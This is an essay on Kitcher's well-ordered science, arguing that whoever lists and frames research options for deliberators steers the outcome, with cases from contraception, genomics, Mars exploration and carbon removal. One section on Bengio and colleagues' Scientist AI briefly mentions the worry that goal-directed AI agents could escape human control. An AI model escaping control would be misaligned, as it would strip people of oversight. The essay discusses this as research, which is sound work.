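# The power of whoever tells deliberators which research is possible

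## Kitcher's procedure and where information enters it

Well-ordered science is the philosopher Philip Kitcher's ideal for deciding what scientists should study. He set it out in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) and revised it in *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011). It holds that a society has the right research agenda when the agenda matches what representatives of all its viewpoints would choose after learning what science has found, what it could look for next and what their fellow citizens need. Kitcher calls these representatives ideal deliberators. They only partly understand the possibilities at first, so somebody has to tell them which lines of research exist, what each might deliver, how likely it is to succeed and what it would cost. This informant might be a scientist, the organiser of a citizens' panel or an AI system. The informant has no vote but may still influence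 the result, because deliberators can only weigh the options they have heard about.

### Why Kitcher rejects both simple answers

Any society has more questions than it can pay to answer. Kitcher holds that their importance depends on what people are curious about and what they need to do, not on nature alone. He sets aside the view that some ends are worthy whatever anyone prefers, partly because he finds it hard to separate what is good for a person from what that person would want on reflection. His standard therefore starts from preferences, and the difficulty is deciding whose preferences count and how well informed they must be.

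One way to set the research agenda is to follow people's preferences as they stand. Under what Kitcher calls vulgar democracy, scientists should pursue a project if and only if a majority would vote for it. Committees could choose the projects without holding a vote, provided their choices matched what the majority would have said. Kitcher thinks this is a very bad ideal, because people's wishes often rest on impulse or ignorance. He expects it to lead to what he calls a tyranny of the ignorant, in which science would drop questions whose interest takes some background to see, favour quick benefits and pour money into a few fashionable topics.

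The opposite candidate is rule by experts. Kitcher separates internal elitism, in which scientists set the agenda alone, from external elitism, in which they share the decision with the people who fund the research. He thinks many rich democracies practise external elitism while their scientists keep pushing for the internal kind. He objects that such groups miss needs they do not share. In *Toward a Pragmatist Philosophy of Science* (2013), he argues that if funders divided money for medical research among equally tractable diseases according to the harm each one does, many conditions that afflict the world's poor would receive at least a hundred times what they now get.

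Defenders of external elitism can reply that paymasters must please voters or customers, so public wishes influence the agenda anyway. Kitcher answers that paymasters would be responding to uninformed wishes, that they can often do better by ignoring a small minority spread thinly across electoral districts, and that they have reason to manipulate what their customers want in whatever direction is most profitable.

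Kitcher takes another argument for elitism more seriously. It holds that informing citizens will either be impossibly slow or be too superficial to change their views, in which case the society returns to vulgar democracy. He admits that he cannot specify a mechanism that would avoid both problems, because the sociological data do not exist, and asks only that critics not dismiss the project before anyone has tried it. But the procedure has an advantage over a plain vote only if informing people substantially changes their wishes, and an influence strong enough to do that is also strong enough to be misused.

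### The procedure in order

Kitcher models deliberation about science on a family deciding how to spend a free evening together. Family members make proposals and explain them, learn about the options and each other, and settle on a plan that nobody finds too unattractive. A vote at the start would have produced a different plan. Kitcher notes that deliberators about science, unlike the family, do not know the options well, so his procedure for committing people and money to projects begins with a stage that the family could skip.

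In that stage, tutoring, the deliberators learn why various lines of research matter, both for understanding and for practice, with the help of significance graphs, Kitcher's diagrams of how scientific questions draw their importance from other questions and from human purposes. Each deliberator considers how the possible inquiries bear on goals they already had, then lists the outcomes they would like research to promote, with a measure of how strongly they want each. Kitcher calls these tutored preferences. The deliberators supply the goals and the strength of each preference, but they rely on outside information about what research could do for those goals.

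Kitcher is vague about who outside the deliberating group supplies its information. In describing this stage, he speaks of "transmitting information" about "potential lines of inquiry" without saying who transmits it. Later in the chapter, when he compares ways of governing science, he describes an "enlightened democracy" in which scientific experts tutor the decision-makers, so scientists are presumably the tutors in the ideal version too. But he doesn't say anywhere in the chapter who compiles the list of potential lines, or by what rule a line gets onto it.

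Next, the deliberators explain their tutored preferences to one another and give their reasons. Each listens to the others as people with an equal claim to see their hopes realised, and nobody may expect others to give up their wishes permanently. Preferences change a second time at this stage, and everything that changes them comes from the deliberators themselves.

They then draw up a collective list of outcomes with a weight on each. If all arrive at the same list, they adopt it. If they favour different lists but each can name several that he or she would accept as fair, they look for lists that everyone accepts, and vote if there is more than one. If no list is acceptable to all, they vote on every list that anyone has called fair. Kitcher concedes that such a procedure can give odd results in some hypothetical cases, citing the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem on the limits of combining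 individual rankings, and hopes that these cases are rare. The collective list ranks outcomes, such as a treatment for a disease or an answer to an old puzzle, but does not yet rank projects.

To get from outcomes to projects, the procedure uses experts' feasibility forecasts, which estimate how likely each line of research is to deliver what the deliberators want. Kitcher identifies the experts by following chains of deference from the deliberators to scientists in general, then to a particular field, a subfield, and so on. He requires the experts to be disinterested and excludes anyone whose own wishes are affected by the project. In the easy case, the experts agree on exact probabilities. If they disagree, can offer only a range, or dispute who the experts are, the procedure records which groups gave which estimates and how many fully informed deliberators back each group in light of its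 past performance.

A disinterested arbitrator now turns the wishes and forecasts into candidate agendas. For each possible budget, the arbitrator considers the ways of dividing it among projects that respect the moral limits the deliberators have agreed. To calculate a division's expected utility, the arbitrator multiplies the weight of each outcome on the collective list by the chance that the division will bring it about, then adds up the products. The arbitrator keeps the permitted division with the highest expected utility, or all of those that tie for it. In the simple case the arbitrator has nothing to decide, because the deliberators supply the weights and the experts supply the probabilities.

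When the experts disagree, the procedure again depends on judgement. The arbitrator must work through different choices of probabilities and pick the set of divisions that best fits the majority view among those whom deliberators most often regard as experts. Kitcher gives no formula for this, but supposes that the arbitrator does what a reasonable and impartial person does when authorities conflict.

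Finally, the deliberators choose a budget and its agenda, by consensus if possible and otherwise by majority vote. This is the first time they choose among allocations of money to actual projects, and they see only the allocations that remain after the arbitrator's calculations. A project missing from the original list cannot appear in any of these allocations, so it receives no money, however much the deliberators might have valued its results.

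The deliberators set the moral limits on research in a separate discussion, where they argue about who has rights and what those rights forbid, and vote if they cannot agree. Decisions about applying results follow the main procedure again, with updated knowledge. The deliberators revise their wishes, the experts revise their probabilities, and the arbitrator offers new options.

### Matching the result, and the changes of 2011

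For Kitcher, science is perfectly well-ordered when a society's institutions reliably produce, by whatever route, the decisions that the ideal deliberators would have reached. He does not propose that anyone actually carry out the procedure. He thinks a population-wide discussion modelled on it would quite probably be an extraordinarily bad idea, because real people negotiate imperfectly and negotiation uses up resources.

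Critics have objected to this separation of result from process. Jaana Eigi (2016), in *The Social Organisation of Science as a Question for Philosophy of Science*, collects several objections, including Jeroen Van Bouwel's that a central planner giving orders to every scientist could in principle satisfy the standard. In a largely admiring review, *Science's Social Responsibility*, Dale Jamieson (2002) doubts that outsiders can tell what the ideal would exclude. He sees nothing in the ideal to stop deliberators from giving up particle physics for a war on ageing, and he suspects that Kitcher sometimes reads his own policy views into their verdict. Arnon Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, goes further, arguing that there is no reason to measure science against hypothetical deliberation at all.

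If nobody runs the procedure, somebody still has to estimate what it would have produced, and that estimate also needs a list of options and a set of forecasts. The informant's job then passes to whoever designs the institution or judges how well it is doing.

The 2011 book, *Science in a Democratic Society*, changes much around this core. Matthew Brown notes in his review that Kitcher extends the ideal from choosing research to accepting findings as public knowledge and using them. Brown also thinks Kitcher reverses his treatment of significance. In 2001 scientists could work out which questions were significant and bring the answer to the deliberation, whereas in 2011 the deliberation itself settles what is significant and the graphs help with communication. In principle, this takes some authority away from the experts.

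Kitcher also widens the range of people represented. In 2001 he preferred deliberators who represent one society's citizens and learn about the needs of outsiders. The later ideal conversation includes all human points of view, including those of future people. *Well-Ordered Philosophy?* (Jung, Kaiser and Seide 2013) describes its three stages with quotations from Kitcher's book. The deliberators first learn the state of the fields of inquiry and hear about "a range of options now available". They then adjust their preferences to one another's, and finally assess consequences with the help of expert witnesses. When the witnesses disagree, the deliberators themselves receive the rival forecasts, the grounds for them and the forecasters' track records. In his 2013 essay, which follows the 2011 version, Kitcher has the deliberators work out the research plan themselves, without an arbitrator.

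Deliberators who see the experts disagree can better resist a slanted forecast, but the option list has no comparable protection. The tutors in the 2013 essay are "people who convey the current state of knowledge", and the first practical step Kitcher recommends there is a systematic survey showing which lines of research have exciting prospects. He does not say who should produce it. Eigi describes two reference works that Kitcher proposes in the 2011 book, an "atlas of scientific significance" covering the achievements and openings of each field and an "index of human needs" recording what different groups find most urgent. The atlas would be a very large option list, and its compilers would have to decide which openings to include.

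Kitcher also wants some real deliberation. He suggests tutoring small representative groups of citizens, and Eigi reports that he is interested in citizens' juries and in deliberative polling, in which organisers brief a sample of the public and let it discuss an issue before recording its opinions. According to a discussion of the book in the Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal, the groups would go "behind the scenes" of science and report back to their communities, and might even arbitrate some difficult questions. Unlike the tutors in the ideal procedure, their tutors would be real people with careers and enthusiasms.

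### Selecting, forecasting and framing

An informant can steer such a procedure by choosing which options to present, predicting what they will deliver, and framing them. Kitcher gives examples of all three when he describes how real science falls short of the ideal, though he does not classify them this way.

Selection determines which lines of research the deliberators hear about. It begins when they are tutored and also limits the arbitrator, who can divide money only among projects already under consideration. Some selection is unavoidable. Jung and colleagues point out that tutors could not cover everything and that their choices might simply reflect their own preferences, though the point is made about philosophy, where Jung and colleagues expect the problem to be worst. Kitcher illustrates selection with a story about the contraceptive pill, which he says may or may not be true. Suppose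 that men would have preferred a pill for women and women a pill for men, and that the original researchers consulted only the men. Women then had to choose between the female pill and much cruder methods. Because the female pill had been developed first, a male pill would have cost more to bring to the same standard, so even women who would have preferred it at equal cost might reasonably stay with what existed.

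Forecasts enter at the experts' stage, through the probabilities and the costs. Kitcher's example is the Human Genome Project, the effort to map and sequence human DNA. Its champions told Congress that biomedical breakthroughs were likely, and the public took this to mean that treatments were close. Kitcher thought the record of molecular medicine was much more mixed. He expected the project's immediate practical result to be a great many genetic tests, often with little useful advice to go with them. Overstating the chance of cures raises a project's expected utility even if the deliberators' weights don't change.

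Framing changes which considerations weigh most without changing the list or the numbers. It can enter whenever somebody describes a project, first during the tutoring, when deliberators are working out how research bears on their goals, and again when they compare the finished agendas. The genome project could be described in several ways. Some supporters presented it as a way to protect American leadership in biotechnology, and the testimony to Congress was about disease. Kitcher says that for most of the scientists, the deeper attraction was that sequencing the DNA of simpler organisms would help biologists understand how living things develop and function. He thinks well-tutored citizens might well have backed the project for that reason. Those who heard mainly about jobs and cures could back it too, but they would have less reason to ask about counselling for patients or discrimination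 by insurers.

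## The case that informing is not deciding

People often rely on others for information without handing over the decision. A patient who learns the odds of two operations from a surgeon still chooses between them, and accurate odds help whichever one the patient chooses. A defender of Kitcher's procedure can say the same of its experts, who estimate how likely each project is to produce each outcome, while the deliberators decide how much they want it.

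Suppose two projects cost the same. Project A has a 50 per cent chance of producing a treatment for a disease and a 10 per cent chance of solving an old puzzle in physics. Project B's chances are 20 and 60 per cent. Deliberators who give the treatment a weight of 10 and the puzzle a weight of 5 should choose A, which has an expected utility of 5.5 (0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × 5) against 5 for B. Deliberators who swap the weights should choose B, by 7 to 3.5. Both groups used the same four forecasts and reached opposite decisions, so the forecasts alone did not determine the choice.

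The defence depends on accuracy. If an enthusiast for B reported its chance of producing the treatment as 30 per cent instead of 20, B would score 6 with the first group, which would choose it over A. Kitcher therefore needs a reason to expect honest estimates.

### Kitcher's safeguards

Part of the protection comes from how experts gain their standing. Under Kitcher's chains of deference, a geneticist cannot appoint herself judge of a sequencing project, because other scientists have to refer the deliberators to her. But after the first link, scientists are vouching for other scientists, so an enthusiasm shared by a whole field could go unchecked.

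Kitcher bans experts with a stake in a project from judging it, but he admits in a footnote that in the real world the people most competent to judge may all have an interest in it. For his ideal, he thinks it is enough to imagine experts who know everything the actual judges know and have no personal stake, but real institutions cannot remove the conflict that way.

His third safeguard is the procedure's record of rival verdicts when experts disagree. In the example, the first group of deliberators should switch from A to B once B's chance of producing the treatment passes 25 per cent. If one set of experts says 20 and another says 30, the deliberators see both figures, not just the enthusiast's. They can also see that their decision depends on which figure is right, and whose earlier forecasts came true. Track records are less useful for research that takes decades, since few of the forecasts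 will have been tested.

Asking for probabilities also helps because a scientist who simply announces that a line of research will work has already decided how much evidence is enough. That decision should depend partly on how bad it would be to be wrong. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk. Irzık and Kurtulmus, in *Well-Ordered Science and Public Trust in Science*, illustrate it with an investor who asks three people about a new company and is told by all of them to invest everything. The first knows nothing about investment, the second is competent but more comfortable with risk than the investor, and the third is competent and as cautious as the investor. Irzık and Kurtulmus think the investor should ignore the first, invest some money on the second's advice and follow only the third's advice completely.

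An adviser who gave the odds instead of a recommendation would let the investor apply his own caution. This supports Kitcher's division of labour but doesn't remove the problem, because scientists also decide how cautious to be when they choose the methods and standards of evidence behind a forecast. Irzık and Kurtulmus therefore say that the public can trust scientists more fully when it has good reason to believe they weigh possible errors the way the public would.

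### Brokers and mapmakers

Kitcher's safeguards mostly protect the forecasts. The political scientist Roger Pielke also considers the list of options. His "honest broker of policy alternatives" tries to widen the range of choice instead of arguing for one course. If asked about research on a disease, an honest broker would describe work on prevention and sanitation as well as the drug their own laboratory hoped to develop. Pielke contrasts honest brokers with "stealth issue advocates", researchers whose reports favour one side and leave its value assumptions hidden, sometimes unintentionally.

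In *Cartography of pathways*, Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015) take a similar approach to large assessments of environmental policy but reject the strict separation of facts and values. They argue that words such as "risk", "efficiency" and "vulnerability" bring value judgements into what looks like plain description. An expert who only looks for means to goals that others have set may therefore still be prescribing policy.

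They also think people cannot settle their goals without knowing what pursuing them would involve. In their hypothetical example, a government wants to keep global warming below 2°C at the lowest cost. It taxes carbon and subsidises renewable energy, and the country comes to rely heavily on crops grown for fuel. Clearing land for the crops could release more greenhouse gases, and food prices could rise. The government would then have to add food security to its goals, and might even reconsider the 2°C target. Kitcher's deliberators could face the same difficulty if they fixed the weights on their collective list before knowing what the research would require.

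Edenhofer and Kowarsch propose that researchers act as mapmakers. Researchers would work with the people affected to describe several pathways, each made up of goals, means and likely consequences, and would state the value assumptions behind each one. Scientists would need to agree only on the quality of each description. The public would then debate the pathways, policymakers would choose, and researchers would later check what had happened. Having several workable pathways would make it harder for politicians to claim that science had left them no alternative.

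This defence is better than the simple division between values and probabilities because it allows for the values informants bring, but it has a limited record so far. Edenhofer and Kowarsch say that the model already guides, to some extent, the part of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that assesses ways of cutting emissions. In 2014 that group compared several levels of ambition without recommending one. Edenhofer and Kowarsch accept that the model needs more testing and expect some governments to resist having their policies evaluated.

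No assessment can cover every pathway, and Edenhofer and Kowarsch concede that the people choosing which ones to study may be biased. They propose involving policymakers and other affected groups in the choice, and picking pathways that reflect the main political disagreements. In Kitcher's story of the contraceptive pill, asking women would have put a male pill on the list. Consultation helps less with research that only a few specialists have heard of, because no outside group knows to ask for it. Researchers can propose such options themselves, as Edenhofer and Kowarsch hope they will, but they then decide which of their ideas to put forward.

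### An expert with nothing at stake

An AI system with no goals of its own might be the expert with no stake in the outcome whom Kitcher had to imagine. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose such a system, which they call Scientist AI. Their main worry is that AI agents, which plan and act to achieve goals, could escape human control. But they also want scientists to use the system to speed up research, and they compare a trustworthy AI to an idealised, selfless scientist.

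The design has two parts. A world model generates causal theories that could explain the available data and weights them by probability. An inference machine then uses those theories to estimate how likely a proposed answer to a question is to be true. Deliberators might ask how likely a new malaria vaccine is within ten years at a given level of funding. Given the world model, each such question has exactly one correct probability, and the system is trained to approximate it. A system that gave that probability could not also skew its answer to favour a particular project.

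Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts items into classes is not goal-directed if its designers train it in a standard way to give accurate probabilities, but it would become so if they gave one class twice the weight of another.

Two other features would help the system inform people about research. It would distinguish what people say from what is true, so it should not expect a cure merely because many grant applications promise one. It could also make forecasts for an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence. Bengio and colleagues are concerned here with self-fulfilling predictions, such as an election forecast that changes the result. A forecast that a field has no future could likewise fulfil itself by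 driving away funding and students.

Scientist AI is a research plan. According to the plan, any real version would only approximate the correct probabilities, though more computing power would bring it closer. Even if the plan succeeded completely and gave the deliberators an excellent forecaster, they would still need somebody to choose the projects, because the promise of a single correct answer covers only the queries people put to the system.

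The earlier example could also include a project C that costs the same as the others and has a 60 per cent chance of producing the treatment and a 50 per cent chance of solving the puzzle. It would score 8.5 with the first group of deliberators and 8 with the second, so both would choose it. If nobody asks about C, both groups will end up with a worse project, even if the system's answers about A and B are perfect.

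The deliberators could ask the system to draw up the list, but it would need a rule for what to include. Ranking projects by their chance of success would favour safe and modest work. Ranking them by expected benefit would require the deliberators' weights, which in Kitcher's procedure they form only after learning what is possible. Listing everything would avoid the choice but produce more than anyone could read. By Bengio and colleagues' test, a rule that favours one kind of project looks like a preference, much as the extra weight on one class does. That preference would come from whoever wrote the rule. So a system without goals could remove one motive for slanted forecasts but still produce a slanted list.

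Framing raises a similar problem on a smaller scale. The design separates the probability of an event from the probability of the words that describe it, so rewording a project should not change its forecast. But the system would explain its answers in summaries, which have to leave things out. Users could ask for more detail, but they would need to know which points mattered.

A defender might reply that such a system would let deliberators build the list for themselves. They could start with a rough list, learn from it and keep asking about other possibilities far longer than a human tutor would tolerate. I think this is right, but their questions would still depend on what they had already heard.

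### If nobody is ever tutored

Kitcher's defenders can also point out that his deliberation is hypothetical. If nobody carries it out, no actual tutor has power over anyone. A funding agency meets the ideal by arriving at the right agenda, whoever advised it.

This helps only if somebody can work out what the right agenda is. Larroulet Philippi (2019) argues in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem* that nobody can. He distinguishes ideals that consist of a procedure from ideals that consist of an answer. Free and fair elections are a procedure, so a society follows the ideal by holding them and accepting the result. Kitcher's ideal for the research agenda is an answer, so the society must find out, without running the deliberation, which projects the deliberators would have chosen.

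Larroulet Philippi compares this with the philosopher John Rawls's attempt to derive principles of justice from an imagined choice. Rawls made the choice easier to predict by hiding from the choosers who they were, assuming that they all wanted the same basic goods, and giving them a short list of principles. Philosophers still argue about whether he predicted it correctly. Kitcher's deliberators, by contrast, know who they are, want different things, and must decide how much support to give every project in science.

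Kitcher does expect one particular result, that the deliberators would divide money for medical research in proportion to the harm each disease does. He calls this the "fair-share" principle. Larroulet Philippi replies that they could just as plausibly favour the diseases of the worst-off. They might also spend equally on easy and difficult diseases, or spend more on the difficult ones so that all patients had similar prospects. He finds nothing in the ideal that settles which they would choose. Even a correct principle for medicine would not show how to divide money between medicine and cosmology.

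Keren reaches the same difficulty by asking why democracy is valuable. If democratic decisions tend to produce good policies, an imagined deliberation could do better, because we can stipulate that it meets every condition for choosing well. But he notes that "we are not very good at predicting" what it would choose. If we were, he argues, we would have a powerful reason to stop governing by actual votes, since we could get the same benefits without them.

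These objections make actual informants relevant again, since anyone who claims to know what the ideal deliberators would choose is guessing. Kitcher's safeguards apply to the experts inside the imagined procedure. They do not stop a funder or a philosopher with a favourite cause from speaking for the deliberators.

The guesses may still be useful. Larroulet Philippi cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that we can recognise an improvement in justice without knowing what a perfectly just society looks like. Similarly, we don't need to know the ideal research budget to see that researchers made a mistake if they ignored women's wishes about contraception. Keren would keep the imagined deliberation as a warning, and have an agency reconsider its priorities if it seems that such deliberators would reject them. Both uses put some limit on what an informant can get away with, but only if somebody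 has already noticed the neglected need.

Larroulet Philippi doubts that a panel of real citizens could come close enough to the ideal to predict its result. The panel could not represent every affected interest, its members could not gain a wide understanding of all the lines of research, and real people do not devote themselves to promoting one another's wishes. Irzık and Kurtulmus are more hopeful about Kitcher's proposal to approximate the ideal through deliberative polling, which they say most of his critics have ignored. On either view, the panel's members would have to learn about the research from real tutors.

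### How much citizens need to know

If citizens had to match the experts' knowledge before taking part, they would depend on their tutors for almost everything. Kitcher's emphasis on significance suggests an easier standard, under which citizens know enough when they understand how a research question came to seem important and what values are at stake in it, and feel able to give an opinion. This standard gives the experts less authority because citizens judge for themselves when they are ready, without having to pass a test on the technical facts.

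In 2014 NASA and ECAST, a network that organises public deliberation about technology, held forums in Arizona and Massachusetts that came fairly close to this. Small groups of citizens compared three ways of exploring Mars: a crew in orbit with robots on the ground, a short human landing, and a permanent settlement. ECAST prepared the briefing with information from NASA, and participants could suggest their own ideas. In the recorded discussions, more than half of the debates about Mars centred on values, and nobody complained of lacking the expertise to take part. Participants at one table agreed, without needing an expert to tell them, that astronauts who understood the danger should be free to accept it.

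That is good evidence that lay people can reason about ends for themselves, but their confidence is a poor test of the briefing. It contained little history of why people had come to want to explore Mars, and the participants did not press for more. One of them noticed that the cost of a mission was missing and suspected that the planners were too ashamed of the figure to give it. She could notice this because the briefing described the mission without giving a price. If the organisers had left out a fourth kind of mission, the participants would have been much less likely to notice.

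## The case that the informant sets the agenda

An organiser who leaves an option out of a briefing rejects it without a vote or an argument. Critics of Kitcher's procedure can say that informants make decisions like this all the time, and that these decisions matter more than the deliberators' later choice. Political scientists described this kind of power long before Kitcher wrote about science.

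### Power over what people decide about

In *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960), the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued that political groups compete over which conflicts get onto a crowded agenda. Unlike college debaters, who accept the question in advance, political opponents rarely agree on what the question is, because settling it gives one side an advantage. He therefore called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power", and formal models of voting have since shown how an agenda-setter can use it.

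Kitcher's tutors define the alternatives when they tell deliberators which lines of research exist. They may meet less resistance than a politician would, because the deliberators know little about the possibilities at first and may have no rival list to offer, unlike the political opponents Schattschneider describes, who each have a question they would rather fight about.

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz extended the idea to disputes that never start. Many of their colleagues studied power by looking at who won open disagreements. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), Bachrach and Baratz argued that powerful people can also use a community's values, myths and procedures to confine its decisions to safe issues. They called this nondecision-making.

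Kitcher describes something similar in the debate over the Human Genome Project. One reason for the project was that genetic testing could prevent the births of children with devastating diseases, with the goal of reducing the number of children whose lives go very badly. When Kitcher was writing, about a million American children lived in apartments with toxic levels of lead, and no programme existed to clean them up. Anyone who shared the goal had reason to compare sequencing with removing lead, and with research into cheaper ways of removing it. The project's supporters did not offer that comparison. Kitcher thinks the neglect probably reflects the fact that most of the families in those apartments belonged to ethnic minorities.

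Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the idea of a nondecision points to some neglected areas but requires nothing that the ordinary study of decisions cannot provide. His objection has some force when applied to research, because an investigator can find out who drafted a list of options and what they crossed out. Debnam also complained that the term mixes up covert control with biases that nobody in particular directs. Kitcher's example shows why the difference matters, since he thinks the genome project's supporters quite possibly never saw that their goal also favoured removing lead. An investigator could catch a tutor who had hidden a rival project, but the drafts would contain no trace of a project that never occurred to the tutor.

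The encyclopedia entry *Nondecision Making* recommends bringing more people into decisions and notes that this requires improving what they know. This is sensible advice for a town council, because residents can learn a good deal from one another. But in setting research agendas, participants would still depend on scientists to do much of the teaching.

Steven Lukes went further still in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), arguing that people can exercise power over others by shaping what those others want, so that there is no grievance to suppress. Tutoring is an obvious candidate for this kind of power because it is meant to change what deliberators want. Kitcher's defenders can answer that learning the truth does not put anyone under another person's control. For example, a patient who stops wanting an operation after hearing its risks has not lost any freedom.

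Lukes needs some way to distinguish that patient from someone whose adviser has misled them. He appeals to people's real interests, which he links to what they would choose if they were free of the other person's power. Kitcher's tutored preferences look like a good measure of those interests, but to tell whether the tutoring itself went wrong, we would need to know what the same people would want after better tutoring. Researchers who study citizens' panels can measure how much a briefing changes opinions, but they need a further standard to judge whether it improved them.

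### Tutors with passions of their own

Agenda power would be less worrying if the people who held it had no favourites. Eigi argues that Kitcher cannot assume this, given what he says elsewhere about scientists. Scientists are members of society, so the ideal deliberation has to represent their hopes too. Kitcher imagines researchers conveying their fascination with the human family tree until the other deliberators share it. Yet he also expects scientists to describe the significance and prospects of each field impartially. Scientists, unlike lay deliberators, must therefore plead for their own research while also helping the others judge it.

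Kitcher's ban on interested experts is easier to apply to a forecast about one project than to a survey of a whole field. The people who know a field well enough to survey it have usually spent their careers there, and most of them would gain if it grew.

Kitcher's description of actual scientists makes the problem worse, because he says in *Science in a Democratic Society* that they tend to overrate the importance and promise of their own fields. His earlier book *The Advancement of Science* used simplified models to show that personal ambition, stubbornness and deference to authority need not stop a scientific community from making progress. But, as Eigi points out, he never gives a similar argument for his disinterested tutors.

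Eigi considers a reply on Kitcher's behalf, that the disinterested tutor is a standard to aim for. Kitcher treats keeping value judgements out of science the same way, since he thinks scientists should attempt it as far as they can. He also wants scientific communities to cultivate better norms and attitudes. Eigi answers that Kitcher explains how imperfect people could approach his other ideals, but does not give even a "how possible" story for this one.

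A defender could try to supply the story from Kitcher's own earlier work. If scientists from competing fields tutored the deliberators together, their ambitions might partly cancel out, since a cosmologist has good reason to question an oceanographer's optimistic forecast when both want the same money. This should help with exaggeration, but it is less likely to help a project that no field has adopted, or to challenge a belief that all the tutors share, such as that science in general deserves a larger budget.

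### Descriptions that favour one answer

Even a tutor without ambitions would have to choose how to describe the research. Eigi draws here on the political theorist Mark Brown (not Matthew Brown, who reviewed Kitcher's book). Mark Brown argues that representing something also changes it. Scientists alter the things they study by working on them, and political institutions help people form the interests that their representatives then speak for. He rejects the idea that scientists mirror nature as it already is, or that politicians mirror a public will that exists before politics.

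Kitcher agrees with much of this. He compares scientific theories to maps, which reflect the purposes of the people who draw them, and he thinks values emerge from conversation. Eigi objects that Kitcher forgets this in his account of tutoring, where experts are supposed to report the state of their field neutrally. Brown finds the same assumption in the rules for American advisory committees, which he thinks treat experts as having no interests and the other members as having no expertise.

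Kitcher could reply that a map drawn for a purpose can still be accurate. A cycling map leaves out most of what a geologist wants to know, but it shows the roads in the right places. He could add that deliberators are supposed to revise their wishes in response to what they learn, so it is no objection that tutoring changes them. Both points seem right. Brown's argument shows that a tutor cannot avoid influencing people, but not that the tutor decides what they will choose. To show that, a critic would need a case in which the description itself favours one answer.

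Eigi finds such a case in the philosopher Hugh Lacey's work on seeds. Researchers in agricultural biotechnology usually study a seed as a biological object and ask how to increase its yield. Companies can then patent the improved seed and sell it to farmers. In other farming traditions, people treat seed as part of a repeating cycle of planting that depends on local ecology and cooperation. Lacey argues that the biotechnology research tends to undermine those traditions because it favours large, capital-intensive farms that grow a narrow range of crops.

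Suppose a tutor asks deliberators which research would do most to end hunger and gives them accurate forecasts of yields. They might well choose genetically modified crops, and could do so without discussing who would own the seed or what would happen to small farms. Kitcher expects well-ordered science to support such crops, because existing agriculture fails to feed many people in parts of Africa and Asia. He leaves safety to testing, and patents to political regulation. Eigi objects that he never asks whether the approach could harm the people it is meant to help, and the philosopher Heather Douglas has criticised him for ignoring alternatives such as agroecology.

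Kitcher has a reasonable defence. He describes genetically modified crops only as "potentially valuable tools", and hungry people may care more about a reliable harvest than about preserving traditional farming. Governments can also change patent rules without abandoning the research. Representatives of small farmers would be among the deliberators and could object if the plan threatened the farmers' livelihoods.

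But under this procedure those farmers only tell the others what they need, and the experts supply the facts. Eigi thinks the farmers should also be able to challenge the experts' categories, and she cites one of Kitcher's own examples in support. Primatologists used to concentrate on the behaviour of males, and they began to study females more closely as more women joined the field. Kitcher concludes that scientific communities should be more diverse. Eigi would extend the lesson to the lay deliberators, who may notice assumptions that the scientists share. This would reduce the tutors' power with few drawbacks, and Kitcher's account of democracy doesn't seem to rule it out.

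The farmers' knowledge could also improve the forecasts. Kitcher recognises that a vaccine that works in a rich country may be unusable in a poor one. Eigi adds the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's example of a programme in Bangladesh that failed to improve children's nutrition. In that case, the information that mattered came from anthropologists. A sincere and careful forecast could still have been wrong if it was based only on where a programme had already worked.

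### How an accurate forecast can preserve an old bias

Even a correct forecast can favour the people earlier researchers listened to. Kitcher calls the process in his contraceptive pill story a "Nonrepresentational Ratchet". It can work through the chances of success as well as costs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that women value a good male pill at 10 and a good female pill at 8. At first, the same money would buy a 50 per cent chance of either, so the male pill has the higher expected utility, by 5 to 4. Researchers work on the female pill anyway, and some years later the same money would buy an 80 per cent chance of a good female pill but still only a 50 per cent chance of a good male one. The female pill now has the higher expected utility, by 6.4 to 5, even though women's preferences have not changed and the forecasts are accurate.

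Eigi concludes that well-ordered science could prevent new neglect without repairing past neglect. Deliberators who learn which research is feasible may give up wishes that are hard to satisfy only because nobody tried to satisfy them earlier.

Kitcher does not vouch for the story, and he thinks the preferences were probably more complicated than people often suppose, mainly because of questions about control. Some women may have wanted a method they could manage themselves. Still, *Still no pill for men* (ChoGlueck 2022) points out that men lack a highly effective, reversible method, and blames double standards in biomedical research. Those would add a second source of bias. If reviewers hold male methods to a different standard, a forecast that a male pill will probably not be approved could be accurate because the reviewers are unfair.

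A defender can fairly say that the forecast is correct. The neglected line really has become the worse investment for that sum, and deliberators would gain nothing from believing otherwise. They could also consider spending more. If ten years of steady funding would raise the male pill's chance of success to 80 per cent, its expected utility would be 8, and they could decide whether the improvement was worth the extra money. So they can escape the ratchet. The informant can help by forecasting over a longer period and by explaining why a line looks unpromising, since a probability alone does not show whether researchers tried it and failed or never tried it.

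### How negative emissions became a standard option

Experts changed the range of options in a well-documented case from climate policy. The case involves the same 2014 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) that Edenhofer and Kowarsch used to illustrate their mapmaking model.

The option was bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, or BECCS. Farmers grow trees or crops, which absorb carbon dioxide from the air. Power stations burn them for energy, capture the gas and store it underground. If the whole process works, it takes more carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere than it puts in, which is why people call the result negative emissions.

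BECCS entered the policy debate largely through integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy, land use and the climate. A modeller sets a limit, such as 2°C of warming, and chooses which technologies to include. The model then typically calculates the cheapest way to use them to stay within the limit. Most of these models give less weight to costs further in the future, so removing carbon dioxide late in the century looks cheap beside cutting emissions sharply now. Once modellers had added BECCS, the resulting scenarios used a great deal of it. Most of the 2°C scenarios in the 2014 assessment relied on removing carbon dioxide on a very large scale, although nobody had run BECCS at anything close to that scale.

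In *The Politics of Anticipation* (2018), Silke Beck and Martin Mahony argue that these scenarios helped turn a speculative technology into a normal part of climate policy. Growing the crops would take enormous areas of land, with consequences for food and wildlife, but the technology became central to the 2°C pathways before there was much public debate about whether anyone wanted it. Beck and Mahony think the IPCC should acknowledge that its pathways influence politics as well as inform it, and should open its assessments to a wider range of futures.

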